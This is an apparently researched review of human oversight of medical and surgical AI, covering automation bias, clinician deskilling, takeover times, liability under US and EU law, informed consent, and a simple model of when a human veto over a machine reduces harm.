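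The other is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading by radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI. This is much stronger evidence than a written-case study because it comes from routine care. It shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it didn't test the AI alone.

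That distinction probably explains much of the apparent conflict in the field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human–AI teams, usually on short-term measures. But a team can outperform an unaided clinician and still do worse than the AI alone. Teams do sometimes outperform both. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life explanations in intensive care, staff rated AI drafts revised by a doctor above both the doctors' own texts and the unrevised drafts. However, a writing task with plenty of time for revision is very different from an operation.

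### Do clinicians lose skill?

Deskilling is the loss of a person's own skill after working with automation. It matters for supervision because a surgeon who can no longer do a task well is less able to check a machine doing it, or to take over when it fails.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Sánchez gives the results:

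| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would be serious if the AI caused it, because it would mean that in about one in 17 patients, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. The association remained after statistical adjustment for other differences between the two periods.

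However, nobody assigned the endoscopists to work with or without AI, so there was no control group. Sánchez notes that a different mix of patients, the season or a longer-term trend could also explain the fall. Three months is also too short to show that the endoscopists had lost a skill. They might have become used to a prompt and been less vigilant when they worked without one.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 gives some support to this milder reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

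| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured unaided performance afterwards, whereas the Polish team measured it while the endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations. If both results are right, the decline in unaided performance may fade once the AI is removed.

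The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling, though. Its confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't improve that group's detection rate, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Among the less experienced, ordinary learning over two years could have hidden some deskilling, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, but Pedersen and colleagues say learning over time could have hidden one there too.

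There seems to be no equivalent study of surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that the critical test for trainees is whether their performance persists when the guidance is removed, but it offers no data. An older parallel is open gallbladder removal, which younger surgeons have done less often than their seniors. They mostly never had the chance to learn the skill, rather than losing it, and surgeons who train with AI from the start could be in the same position.

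### How fast people take over

Under supervised autonomy, a surgeon who notices an error still has to take over in time. In 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* called time the most crucial factor in a handover but found that researchers rarely assessed it.

The most relevant measurement comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025), in which the controls of a da Vinci surgical robot operated a driving simulator. Fifteen volunteers typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the simulated car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded and they had to take over. In half the scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped into the road three seconds ahead of the car.

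On average, the volunteers first touched the controls after about 2.7 seconds in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one, so takeover time did little to predict collisions. In the last two of the four scenarios, volunteers who understood the scene better had fewer collisions. Practice improved that understanding but didn't make them faster.

The volunteers were not performing surgery, and a surgeon watching the screen with a foot on a stop pedal would probably react sooner. But an alarm told the volunteers when to act, and a surgeon might not get one. A robot that has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct has not detected an error, so it would not sound an alarm. The surgeon would have to notice the mistake first, and the experiments on wrong advice suggest that the surgeon may never notice it.

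| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Distracted volunteers take over after an alarm (driving simulator) | 2.7–2.8 s |
| Robot's cutting current was on (three live rabbits) | 3.0–4.6 s |
| SRT-H chooses its next step (dead pig organs) | Every 3 s |
| Team detaches a da Vinci from the patient (simulation) | 20.8 s |
| Team starts chest compressions during robotic surgery, first attempt (simulation) | 58.2 s |
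| The same after training | 31.8 s |

Direct measurements of how quickly a robot can injure a patient are hard to find, but the distance an instrument travels before a person takes over is easy to calculate. At 1 cm per second, it moves 2.7 cm in 2.7 seconds, several times the width of a bile duct. To keep that distance below 2 mm, the robot would have to move no faster than about 0.7 mm per second. Closing scissors already around the duct takes less time than any of the takeovers in the table. For cuts and clips, a person who can intervene only after the movement starts is therefore a weak safeguard. A pause for approval beforehand is much stronger, provided that the person really checks.

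Experienced supervisors may wait longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of a mobile robot outside medicine, people who knew the robot well tended to give it more time to solve a problem by itself. Waiting is sensible when a surgical robot misses a grip and can try again, but it would be risky near an artery.

Taking over can also mean moving the robot out of the way. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026) explain in *When seconds matter* that during robotic surgery the surgeon sits apart from the patient and the robot's arms block access to the body. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams practising for a cardiac arrest detached a da Vinci in 20.8 seconds and another robot in 41.0 seconds. Surgeons steer these robots themselves, so autonomy doesn't cause the delays, though more of it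 might add to them. Handing control to the robot can also fail, as it did with the fourth rabbit.

There seem to be no published comparable times for an anaesthetist taking over from an automatic drug pump. The anaesthetist would usually have longer to react, because a drug takes time to act and a second drug can often counter it. But a pump can give a slightly wrong dose for many minutes without any obvious sign, so noticing the error late may be a bigger risk than reacting to it slowly.

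### Remedies that researchers have tested

In the registration experiment, the engineers did one set of checks with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI and a statement of whether it was certain. They trusted this version more, but their accuracy was 68%, compared with 71% when they saw only the AI's verdict. This difference is too small to show that the explanations lowered accuracy, but raising trust without improving accuracy is a bad result for a safety feature.

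An AI system also needs a way to detect its own uncertainty. *PolypSAM-Open*, a 2026 study of colonoscopy software, found that a standard model treated surgical instruments as more familiar than the growths it was trained to find, and drew neat outlines around the instruments. The study proposes a separate score that warns the doctor when an image is unlike the training data. For gallbladder surgery, Cosma and colleagues suggest marking which structures are visible and which the software has only inferred, and avoiding any green light that could look like permission to cut. These are good ideas, but their value depends on how surgeons respond to the warnings.

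**Withholding doubtful advice.** Jabbour and colleagues tested withholding wrong predictions in the same experiment on breathing failure. For some clinicians, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. These clinicians were 55% accurate, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. Needless treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the disease was absent.

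This was close to a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Software in real use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would still show some of them. Clinicians who had used such tools before largely avoided the problem, so people may be able to learn what a hidden prediction means. But these clinicians were also older and more often doctors, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

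Robots can also hand control to a person when the robot's uncertainty is high. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested this on a real da Vinci research robot. Handing over control this way spares the surgeon from having to watch constantly and predict the robot's next move, but it doesn't help when the robot makes a mistake while its measured uncertainty is low.

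**Asking for the clinician's judgement first.** A surgeon who has already identified the duct might be harder to mislead. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 3 points higher than those who saw it afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. The trial therefore doesn't show that asking for the clinician's judgement first raises average accuracy. Asking first may still protect people when the AI is wrong, which an average can hide. That protection is incomplete at best, because in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and wrong feedback still lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points.

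Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors in which deliberate errors in a chatbot's advice made their reasoning worse, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Better evidence supports rehearsing emergencies. Teams in the cardiac arrest study nearly halved their time to chest compressions over three rounds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that 20 simulations cut the time needed to switch from robotic to open prostate surgery by 55%. Both results come from simulations and involve physical routines that a team can drill. Recognising that a plausible label is wrong is a different skill, and practising it would require simulators in which the AI sometimes makes convincing mistakes.

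Regular work without AI is a common proposal for preventing deskilling, but nobody appears to have compared surgeons who do it with surgeons who don't. In the Polish study, endoscopists did an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, occasional unaided cases may not be enough, and hospitals would need to schedule such cases and also measure how well their surgeons perform in them.

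## Who answers for harm, and what patients and surgeons accept

A surgeon who misses a software error may still have to answer for it in court. Suppose a surgeon is removing an inflamed gallbladder using software that colours tissue green where it is safe to cut. The software wrongly colours the main bile duct green, the surgeon cuts it, and the patient needs another operation to repair it. The patient could claim against the surgeon, the hospital and the company that made the software. No court appears to have decided such a case, though the TruDi lawsuits are similar.

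### The surgeon

The claim against the surgeon would normally be for negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe a test that is much the same in the United States and Germany. The patient has to show that the surgeon owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. An injury alone doesn't prove a breach, because competent surgeons sometimes cut the wrong duct.

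In this case, much would depend on whether the surgeon had reached the critical view of safety. If the video shows fat still covering the ducts, the green colour is a poor excuse. In a 2025 white paper for SAGES, *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software. *In the Hands of a Robot*, a 2023 review, finds that courts have mostly treated surgical robots as tools whose actions the surgeon should check. If the view looked complete and most competent surgeons would have made the same mistake, the surgeon has a good defence with or without AI.

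American courts traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily do, but some now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. The change could matter for gallbladder surgery, because most operations in the video audits lacked a correct critical view. A surgeon could argue under the older test that operating without that view is normal, but a jury applying the newer test could decide that the normal practice is careless.

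Suppose the software had correctly coloured the duct red and the surgeon cut it anyway. Hashimoto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a surgeon sticks to a first impression and dismisses a correct finding. The legal test is whether the decision was reasonable given what the surgeon could know at the time, just as it is for the surgeon who followed wrong advice. If the software gave false warnings in half of operations, overruling it might well be reasonable.

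Causation is easier to prove against the surgeon who ignored the warning, because heeding it would have saved the duct. When the software was wrong, the surgeon may have misidentified the duct before it showed green, so the error may have made no difference. That would weaken the claim against the software's maker.

### The hospital and the manufacturer

In many countries, a hospital has to pay for the negligence of surgeons it employs, and it can also be negligent itself. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, its duties are to vet the software, check that it suits the hospital's patients, install updates, monitor performance and withdraw the software if it does badly. In the rabbit experiment, a change of camera alone ruined phase recognition, so a hospital that never tested the software on its own equipment could struggle to defend a negligence claim.

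Hospitals and manufacturers often agree by contract on who will cover the cost of a claim. These agreements can shift the cost from one to the other, but they don't bind the patient, who didn't sign them.

The claim against the manufacturer would be for product liability. Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), written for device makers, describes two kinds of American claim:

- In a design-defect claim, the patient has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. The patient usually also has to show that a different design would have avoided the danger. Here, the alternative could be software that marks danger in red but never gives a green light, as Cosma and colleagues recommend.
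- In a failure-to-warn claim, the patient argues that the manufacturer didn't disclose a limitation. It might have known, for example, that nobody had tested the software on severely inflamed gallbladders.

American manufacturers have an important defence to the second claim, the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets them fulfil their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, point out that this shifts liability from manufacturers towards doctors.

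The rule makes sense for a drug with a known side effect, because the doctor can weigh that risk for each patient. It works less well for software whose errors look just like its correct answers. A manufacturer might warn that its software can mislabel ducts in inflamed tissue and that the surgeon must verify every label. The surgeon would then know to be careful, but not which label is wrong. The rule covers only warnings, so the patient could still argue that the design was defective.

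A further difficulty, according to Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, is that users usually can't see how these models reach an answer. The surgeon can't check the reasoning during the operation, and the patient's lawyers may struggle to reconstruct it afterwards.

### The new European liability rules

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against manufacturers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the previous directive, from 1985. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Several of its provisions would matter in the case of the green duct:

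- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court has to take into account any failure to do so.
- Once the patient has presented a plausible case in court, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court has to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.
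- The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update under its own control.
- The manufacturer owes the patient no less because the surgeon was also at fault.

The last provision differs most from the American position. If the software was defective, the patient could recover the full amount from the manufacturer even if the surgeon carelessly ignored a warning in the manual. The manufacturer could then seek a contribution from the surgeon or hospital under national law. The surgeon could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

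Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the software on its own videos might qualify.

The directive doesn't specify how accurate surgical AI has to be. Software that prevented nine duct injuries for each one it caused would be a great improvement, but it would still injure some patients. If courts treat every serious mislabelling as a defect, manufacturers will have to compensate every patient harmed by one. If courts consider only the software's overall performance, patients harmed by its rare errors may get nothing from the manufacturer. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

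### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The European Commission's *Article 14* says developers must design these systems to allow human oversight. INNOQ's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law, summarises oversight as the ability to monitor, understand, intervene in and override the system.

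Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duct-colouring software could therefore go on sale now and stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14.

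The requirement may also narrow before it takes effect. The same regulation lets the European Commission limit Article 14, among other rules, where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

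Even in full force, Article 14 would have a weakness in how it handles automation bias. It requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes. The experiments on supervisors support that criticism, since a chatbot's errors still misled doctors who had trained in AI. A hospital can meet a duty to make surgeons aware of automation bias without giving them a way to catch it.

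### American device rules

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA device regulation. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals from monitors, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses surgical video is therefore a medical device, and so is an alarm that analyses the blood pressure wave. A program that advises an anaesthetist based on typed notes might be exempt if it shows the basis for its advice clearly enough.

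Hashimoto and colleagues stress that the FDA has not evaluated or authorised general-purpose chatbots for clinical decision support, although surgeons can still consult them. If a patient is harmed, the surgeon will find it hard to argue that relying on one was reasonable.

For software that counts as a device, the FDA considers how far the output drives treatment and how serious the patient's condition is. Green shading on a duct would rank high on both. Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This suits software that improves with more data, but the version in the operating room may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

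According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), most surgical robots are in Class II, for moderate risk, and more autonomous ones may have to move to Class III, which has stricter requirements. That move could leave injured patients with fewer claims against the manufacturer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the full approval process used for most Class III devices blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe.

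### What mock jurors punish

Legal scholars worried that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would be more likely to lose in court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 on 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She was harmed in every version, so the doctor had either accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

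Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge, while American juries have no medical training.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
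|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose, gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose, gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose got the lowest ratings in every group. They also gave five times the usual dose, so their low ratings may not be due only to rejecting the AI's advice. A better test compares doctors who gave the same dose with and against the AI's advice. In 2020, following the advice added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating for either dose. Standard care alone gave little protection, since the doctor who gave the usual dose against the AI's advice scored below the one who gave the unusual dose on its advice.

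Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American pattern held up over time. The four ratings kept the same order, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of what it added earlier. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways. Among German adults, the AI's support added 0.3 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the unusual one.

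Two radiology experiments tested more directly whether people thought the doctor should lose the case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. The share was 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

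Information about the AI's mistakes changed these judgments. In the group where both had missed the bleed, only a third of the participants who were also told how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong sided with the patient. A surgeon's lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the software's error rate, and hospitals have a legal as well as a medical reason to measure it.

In the second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may protect doctors more than patients, since asking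 for the clinician's opinion first didn't clearly improve accuracy in the earlier trial of a collaborative chatbot.

None of these participants judged an operation, heard opposing experts or discussed the case with other jurors, and most real claims settle before trial. The results still suggest that surgeons face more legal risk from ignoring a correct warning than from following a wrong approval. If surgeons come to believe this, they may act on false alarms too. In gallbladder surgery, more patients who could safely have had the whole gallbladder removed would then have only part of it removed, which has a higher rate of bile leaks.

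### Whom the public and surgeons would blame

In the largest survey on surgical robots, Jamjoom and colleagues asked people to assign blame in five stories. Respondents chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible. The team collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries during 2020, recruiting people through social media and a website that paid a dollar per response, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population.

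| What happened | Most often blamed |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating by remote control cut a major blood vessel | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon the wrong location for a blood vessel, which was then cut | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaced a screw in the spine although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned while a surgeon supervised, but the patient's pain got worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
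| A robot performing a cancer operation it had invented could not manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

The second story is close to the case of the green duct, and most people blamed the manufacturer. But they knew from the story that the robot had malfunctioned, which would be the main point in dispute in a real case. A smaller 2024 survey, *Robotic surgery*, had the same limitation. In it, 61.8% of respondents blamed the manufacturer for a "freak robotic malfunction (outside of the doctor's control)".

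Medical workers were more likely than others to blame the manufacturer in the 2024 survey, but slightly more likely to blame the surgeon in the 2020 survey. The difference in wording may explain this, because the 2020 survey included stories in which the surgeon made most of the decisions.

Surgeons seem to accept responsibility. Hashimoto and colleagues report that, in interview and focus-group studies, surgeons generally see themselves as "captain of the ship". These studies tend to be small. One held six online focus groups with 11 surgeons from the EU and seven from the United States. Those surgeons also doubted that manufacturers would be held liable. Doctors' organisations are less willing to accept responsibility. In March 2024, the American Medical Association asked Congress to protect doctors from malpractice claims over AI, according to Law360.

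Questions about blame reveal little about whether patients would agree to the surgery. *Evolving surgical teams* concludes that the public isn't ready for fully automated operations. In the 2024 survey, people ranked the surgeon's experience first more often than any of the other four factors in an operation (83 of 216 people). Neither finding shows what patients would choose if a robot were proven to injure patients less often. The 2020 answers also predate the chatbots that made AI familiar to most people.

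### Is anyone fairly to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. It is fair to blame people for harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control, so when it injures someone, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

One reply is that people don't have to foresee a particular error to be responsible for it. The manufacturer of the duct software can't know which duct it will mislabel, but it can estimate how often it will mislabel one, and it still chooses to sell the software. The hospital chooses to buy it. This reply seems right for most surgical AI today, because its failures have ordinary causes such as too little testing or unfamiliar equipment.

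The argument is harder to answer when everyone has behaved well. Suppose the software was thoroughly tested, causes fewer injuries than surgeons do, and still mislabels a duct that looked normal to everyone in the room. Perhaps nobody is to blame. Surgery already has complications that are nobody's fault, but machines might make them more common, and one hidden software defect could injure patients in many hospitals before anyone noticed.

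The law can also compensate a patient without blaming anyone, as the new European directive does by not requiring proof of carelessness. This covers the patient's costs but doesn't provide someone who can explain what went wrong and take responsibility for it, which many injured people also want.

Members of the public rarely see a responsibility gap. Only 308 of the 10,955 answers in the 2020 survey were that no party was responsible. This is weak evidence against Matthias's argument, because the survey invited people to pick a culprit and their choices may have been unfair.

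A second argument is that a surgeon supervising a robot could be blamed unfairly for its failures. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The surgeon is formally in charge, but the robot can close a pair of scissors before the surgeon can take over.

Jamjoom and colleagues see support for this in their survey, where people blamed the surgeon most often across the two stories about autonomous robots (39.5% of answers). They describe these surgeons as having little or no part in the decisions. But the surgeon in the hip story recommended the operation, which went as planned, so the recommendation itself may have been the mistake. The surgeon in the cancer story referred the patient for the robot's procedure. Respondents may have been blaming those choices rather than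 a failure to stop the robot. A better test would describe a surgeon with no say in the choice of treatment and too little time to intervene.

Defenders of human supervision reply that surgeons have control earlier, because they can refuse to use the robot, insist on a pause before each cut, or stop when the view is poor. This is a good reply if the hospital allows those choices, but not if it has bought the robot, scheduled operations on the assumption that it will run without pauses, and told the surgeon nothing about when it makes mistakes.

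*Evolving surgical teams* proposes that AI offer several next steps, each with an estimated chance of success, and that the surgeon select, modify and carry out one. It argues that this would make liability clear. It probably would, but clear liability can still be unfair. A surgeon who can't tell whether an estimate of 94% is sound will usually take the top option, and would then answer for a choice the software had largely made.

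### What patients should be told

Informed consent requires the surgeon to explain an operation, its risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues apply this to AI. For the duct-colouring software, their advice would lead to roughly these disclosures:

- what the software does, and that the surgeon will do all the cutting
- how it can fail, including faults and worse performance in patients unlike those it was trained on
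- how the surgeon will check its labels and when they will overrule them
- how much training and experience the surgeon has with it
- what would differ if the surgeon operated without it

The last item should include the fact that no study has shown that such software reduces bile duct injuries. A surgeon who says only that AI will make the operation safer overstates the evidence. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that some patients already expect AI to be free of error.

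Patients need more detail before consenting to a robot that acts by itself, because they will be asleep when the important decisions arise. The surgeon should explain which steps the robot will perform, whether a person approves each cut, and what will happen if the robot has to stop. Patients can then refuse the robot and still have the operation, if the hospital can offer it without a robot.

*Evolving surgical teams* recommends that patients be able to accept AI in their operation but refuse to let a company train software on the video. Patients should be told how the hospital will make the recording anonymous, how long it will keep it and who will use it, and they should be able to change their minds later. The article also warns against overwhelming patients with technical detail, which is a real risk when someone is in pain and needs an urgent operation.

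If a patient consents to surgery after the surgeon has explained an unavoidable risk, an injury from that risk doesn't by itself make anyone liable. But consent doesn't cover carelessness, so a signed form would not excuse a surgeon who ignored an obviously incomplete view or a hospital that skipped an important update.

Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to obtain a certificate for each AI tool, and suggest that not telling a patient that the surgeon lacks one could then count as a breach of informed consent. Patients could easily understand whether a surgeon is certified, but the certificate's value would depend on what it tested. Completing a course on which buttons to press would be little evidence that a surgeon can recognise a main bile duct that the software has coloured green.

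## Arguments about which decisions should stay with humans

Rules on liability and consent determine who pays for an injury and what the patient is told beforehand, but not which decisions a surgeon should hand to a machine. The four main positions on that question differ in when a person can still say no: before every step, during the step, only when setting the machine's limits, or never.

### Four positions

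The most cautious position is that the surgeon should approve every step. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in the journal Frontiers in Science in May 2026, wants surgeons to stay "procedural leaders" who choose among the AI's suggestions. It takes this view even though it expects that AI "will almost certainly outperform human surgeons in predicting intraoperative outcomes". It gives three reasons why AI is unlikely to decide alone:

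- While people still have a role in the operation, nobody will know whether to blame the person, the algorithm or the manufacturer for an error.
- AI that learns from past data will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and operations that nobody has done before.
- Surgeons usually understand the situation best, so the team's chain of command runs through them.

The argument about emergencies and unusual patients is the most convincing, because existing tests barely cover them. Confusion over blame supports clearer law as much as human control, since a legislature could make the manufacturer liable for whatever its robot does. The chain of command is an even weaker reason, and the article warns that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues. It also cites the finding that people and AI together do worse on average than the better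 of the two alone, especially at making decisions, which is what a surgeon does when choosing among an AI's suggestions.

Axel Krieger, whose group built SRT-H, prefers supervised autonomy. He told Medical Design Briefs in November 2025 that a robot could take over suturing, clipping or cutting while the surgeon supervises, makes the higher-level decisions and can step in at any moment. The robot would announce each action before taking it, such as clipping the artery, and the surgeon could confirm it or tell the robot to clip the duct first.

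If the robot waits for an answer, the surgeon is back to approving every step. Accounts of "Augmented Dexterity", a 2024 proposal by Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive, differ on whether the surgeon must approve movements in advance. In CITRIS's *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*, the robot draws its planned movement on the live picture and the surgeon gives final approval. In HospiMedica's *Robots to Play Larger Role in Surgery Due to Recent AI Developments*, the surgeon watches closely and steps in when necessary. The difference matters for a cut that takes less than a second, because a surgeon who is only watching may not have time to stop it.

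Others would let a machine act alone on defined steps. Daniel Donoho, the neurosurgeon who founded the Surgical Data Science Collective, told Chicago Booth that he supports letting AI intervene during surgery, provided researchers study it carefully, prove it helps and keep monitoring its effects. *Evolving surgical teams* also supports some autonomy, including the water-jet robot that removes prostate tissue within limits the surgeon has drawn, and predicts that future emergency systems will combine automatic chest compressions with heart monitoring and electric shocks.

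The usual argument for this position is consistency. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) points out that surgeon-steered robots reduce fatigue but can't eliminate it, and that results still depend heavily on the individual surgeon. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) proposes a more limited version, in which the robot chooses small movements within pre-approved safety limits. The surgeon chooses the tasks and can override the robot at any time.

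The US health research agency ARPA-H funds work on the fourth position, full autonomy where no surgeon is available. The goal of its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) programme is for robots to "perform entire interventions without direct human input", starting with stroke treatment.

Elon Musk expects humanoid robots to give everyone better surgery than the richest people can get today, according to K-News' *Илон Маск заявил, что роботы в будущем смогут лечить людей лучше врачей* (2026). He cited three operations on his own neck and said surgeons had done the first two wrong. That is a reason to want better surgery, but not evidence that robots will provide it. Participants in a workshop on medical robotics were far more cautious and expected complex soft-tissue surgery to remain human-led "for the foreseeable future", according to *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI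 in Medicine* (2026).

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them are often considering different decisions. Krieger is thinking of placing clips during gallbladder surgery, while ARPA-H is thinking of a stroke patient in a small hospital.

### When a veto reduces harm

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions unless stated otherwise. Suppose a machine is about to act and a person can stop it. The veto reduces expected harm when

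p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·h + c

- p is the chance that the machine's action is harmful.
- d is the chance that the person stops a harmful action in time.
- H is the harm prevented by stopping it.
- f is the chance that the person wrongly blocks a sound action.
- h is the harm of blocking it.
- c is the cost of the delay, which every action incurs.

The left side is the harm that the veto prevents, and the right side is the harm that it causes. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, above which the veto is worth having:

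p > (f·h + c) ÷ (d·H + f·h)

Suppose a person with a veto over the AI stops 60% of its harmful actions, blocks 5% of its sound ones and causes no delay. If a harmful action does 10 times as much harm as blocking a sound one, the veto reduces expected harm when more than about 0.8% of the AI's actions are harmful. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.08%.

For example, suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are harmful and H is 10 times h. The person stops 60 of the 100 harmful actions, which prevents 600 units of harm (counting h as one unit). The person also blocks 495 of the 9,900 sound actions, which causes 495 units. The veto therefore prevents only 105 more units of harm than it causes, even though the person catches most of the errors.

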